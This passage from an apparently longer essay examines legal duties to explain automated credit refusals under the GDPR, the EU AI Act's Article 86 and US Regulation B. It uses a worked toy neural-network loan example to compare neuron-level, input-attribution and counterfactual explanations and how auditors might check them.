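A developer who doubts an explanation can edit the prompt and rerun the model, but people refused credit usually can't, because the company keeps the model private. EU and US law therefore require companies to explain such decisions. Applicants have to be able to understand the explanation, and may want to use it to dispute the refusal or improve their chances next time.

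### A €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and CK wanted that information.

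The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told CK. It had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019, a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The company still provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK then sued the city.

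The information also seemed to be wrong. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, it showed that CK had very good credit, although the actual check had led to a refusal over €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor
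- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires.

### What the court required

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand the decision from it. A company must still provide an explanation when its calculation is complicated. The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

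The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce without looking at any neurons.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible. If the real result differed from the one CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. The ruling doesn't guarantee CK everything on the expert's list, however. CK can demand the personal data and check it for mistakes, but may have to rely on an authority or a court to check the explanation.

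This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under a 2023 CJEU ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. That ruling addressed an objection Dun & Bradstreet could have raised, that the phone operator had made the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

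The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a person makes the final decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask a company that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the high-risk list includes creditworthiness assessments.

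Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore have limited practical effect, according to an argument published by AlgoSoc, because the GDPR already covers much of the same ground. Article 86 would add little in CK's case, but more where a bank employee considers a score before refusing a loan.

The right's start date is less clear. EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing Article 86. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including the chapter with Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk won't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its system is not legally high-risk.

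Even after that date, some lenders may be exempt from the duty. The amending law, available on EUR-Lex, does not cover high-risk systems in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

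The GDPR would still apply to fully automated refusals. EU legislators are negotiating changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and, according to usd, expect to agree in the first half of 2027. Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, says the proposal would keep the right to contest such decisions. Lenders also face a revised Consumer Credit Directive. In *The EU Transparency Revolution* (2026), BCLP expected the directive to take full effect in November 2026 and to strengthen transparency.

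### The US duty to give specific reasons

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history from 1976, according to which applicants benefit from knowing, for example, that a lender refused them because they had recently moved or changed jobs. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes that telling applicants they "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

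The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires lenders to give factors they "actually considered or scored". They can't leave out a principal factor, even if its relevance would puzzle the applicant. But they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also notes that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

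In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. The later one (CFPB, 2023) told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons were not accurate. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general grounds, such as reducing the burden on companies, and identifies no specific error in these two.

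The underlying duty remains, and under an appendix to the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest reason on the form still isn't enough. Regulation B itself changed in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices.

### One applicant, three accounts

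Suppose Ana applies for a loan. She earns €1,800 a month, pays €700 a month towards existing debts, and has lived at her address for one year. The lender uses a small invented network with three neurons. If i is monthly income and d monthly debt repayments, both in hundreds of euros, and y is years at the address, then

A = max(0, i − 10)

B = max(0, 3d − i)

C = max(0, 5 − y)

score = A − 2B − C − 1

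The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0. Ana gets −3:

| Neuron | Active when | Ana's activation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income is above €1,000 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| B | repayments exceed a third of income | 3 × 7 − 18 = 3 | −6 |
| C | the applicant has lived there for less than five years | 5 − 1 = 4 | −4 |
| Constant | always | | −1 |

A neuron-level account for Ana could read: "Neuron A added 8 points, neuron B took off 6 and neuron C took off 4. After a fixed deduction of 1, your score was −3, and you needed 0."

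A list of influential inputs takes more work, because the lender has to decide what to compare Ana with. The US commentary accepts comparisons with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. It assumes that each factor has its own score, but here neuron B combines income and repayments. The lender could instead replace Ana's inputs one at a time with those of a typical applicant and see how her score changes:

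| Input replaced | Typical applicant who barely passed | Change in Ana's score | Typical applicant overall | Change in Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €1,500 | −9 | €2,200 | +10 |
| Repayments | €400 | +6 | €600 | +6 |
| Years at address | 3 | +2 | 6 | +4 |

When Ana is compared with someone who barely passed, her main problem is her debt repayments and her income counts in her favour, but when she is compared with all applicants, her main problem is her income. The lender could truthfully give her either "debt repayments, length of residence" or "income, debt repayments, length of residence" as the reasons for the refusal.

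The counterfactual account is shorter: "With an income of €1,900 and everything else unchanged, the answer would have been yes." The lender could also tell her that repayments of €650, or four years at her address, would have been enough.

### What Ana can do with each account

All three accounts are true of the network, but they aren't equally useful to Ana:

| | Neurons | Influential inputs | Income counterfactual |
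|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | exact in this network | depends on the comparison group | one rerun can check it |
| Intelligibility | poor, even with three neurons | good, but gives no amounts | good |
| Contestability | includes every input, if she can decode it | shows her which records to check | mentions only her income |
| Power to act | no target without further calculation | no target | gives her a target |

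Suppose the lender's records are out of date and Ana has lived at her address for four years. With the right figure, her score would have been 0 and the lender would have approved the loan. Seeing "length of residence" on the list might lead her to check that record. The income counterfactual wouldn't, so she could spend months trying to earn another €100 when she only needed to have the record corrected.

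A counterfactual can also fail when other things change, because it assumes "everything else unchanged", a condition that is easy to overlook. If Ana moves to another city for a job that pays €1,900, her time at the new address is zero. Neuron C's activation rises to 5, her score is −1, and the lender refuses her again.

A good letter would therefore combine the list with a few counterfactuals, which also fits the law better than either alone. The CJEU wants people to understand which of their data the company used, and the income sentence doesn't tell Ana that. In the US, the same sentence would probably leave out a principal reason. The list alone might satisfy a US regulator, but it would give a European court little idea of how the data led to the refusal.

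Explaining the refusal neuron by neuron would work much worse for a real network, which has hundreds of neurons that respond to mixtures of inputs. The explanation could also impress Ana without informing her, much as heat maps reassured some people testing image classifiers.

### Trade secrets and the people in between

Dun & Bradstreet argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Even from the three plain counterfactuals that Ana could receive, a competitor could work out that €100 more income, €50 less in repayments and three more years at an address would each raise her score by the same amount. This holds only when all three neurons are active, as they are for Ana. Once repayments are below a third of income, neuron B is at zero, and another €100 of income adds one point instead of three. But with enough refusal letters, a competitor could reconstruct much of the formula.

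The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

Information can also get lost when nobody lies or keeps secrets. The engineer who built Ana's network knows that neuron B compares monthly repayments with income. A compliance officer shortens this to "debts", and the employee who speaks to Ana repeats that word, so she never learns that her monthly repayments matter. She uses her savings to pay off part of a loan, which shortens the loan but leaves her monthly repayments at €700 and her score at −3.

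In CK's case, the duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score. Article 86 places the duty on the company that uses the system. If that company bought the system, it can pass on only what the supplier provides. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively. For that, lenders may need contracts that require their suppliers to explain individual scores.

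### Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

Internal evidence could help an auditor with access to the model check refusal letters on behalf of people without access, which is the best argument for using it. Both the EU ruling and the US commentary require the stated reasons to be the real ones, and CK's case shows why someone has to check.

For a network like Ana's, an auditor could test whether her repayments mattered by changing them to €650 and running the network again, without looking at the neurons. The auditor would first have to confirm that the lender had supplied the version of the network and the data that produced the refusal. In CK's case, comparing the disclosed result with the one the operator received would have exposed the discrepancy.

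Neurons or features become more useful when no single input corresponds to the suspected reason. Suppose a lender has a language model read applicants' bank statements, and the model infers an applicant's religion from donations, shops and dates of travel. The lender's letter gives "spending pattern" as the reason. The auditor has no religion field to edit and may not think of every purchase that hints at religion. SAE features helped the researchers remove a similar shortcut, based on gender, from the profession classifier.

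Finding a feature for religion would not be enough, because the triage study showed that a model's activations can contain information its answers don't reflect. To make a good case against the lender, the auditor would need to

1. reproduce the refusals from the stored model and data;
2. suppress the feature and show that some refusals become approvals;
3. suppress other features that are just as active and show that this changes far fewer decisions;
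4. confirm the result on applicants who played no part in finding the feature;
5. edit the bank statements, for example by replacing the donations with neutral payments of the same size, and show that this has a similar effect.

This would show that the feature influences decisions, though other explanations of its role might still fit, as they did for the decimal error. The US rule change makes such evidence more relevant. Since July 2026, Regulation B has expressly excluded the "effects test", under which unequal results could count as discrimination even without intent. An auditor may therefore need to show that a model uses a protected characteristic, not just that its refusals fall more heavily on one group.

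Nobody has shown that internal access makes such audits more accurate. A fair trial would give auditors refusal letters, some with deliberately false reasons, and let half of them inspect the model's internals while the others could only change inputs and rerun the model. The results of *AuditBench* and CHIVE are a reason not to assume that auditors with internal access would do better. The trial would also need many letters. If 1% of a lender's letters gave a false principal reason, an auditor who could recognise every false one would have to check 299 randomly chosen letters for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

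The CJEU, Article 86 and the US commentary don't require evidence about neurons or features. The Vienna court's expert came closest by asking for the formula and a year of scores. A neural network's formula includes all its weights, so an expert who received it could recalculate CK's score and study any neuron. But the expert wanted the formula in order to check the result, which doesn't require interpreting the neurons.

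Regulators may not ask for more soon. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. This power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those belonging to very large online platforms or search engines, so it doesn't cover a typical credit scorer. In the US, the CFPB announced in 2025 that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires.
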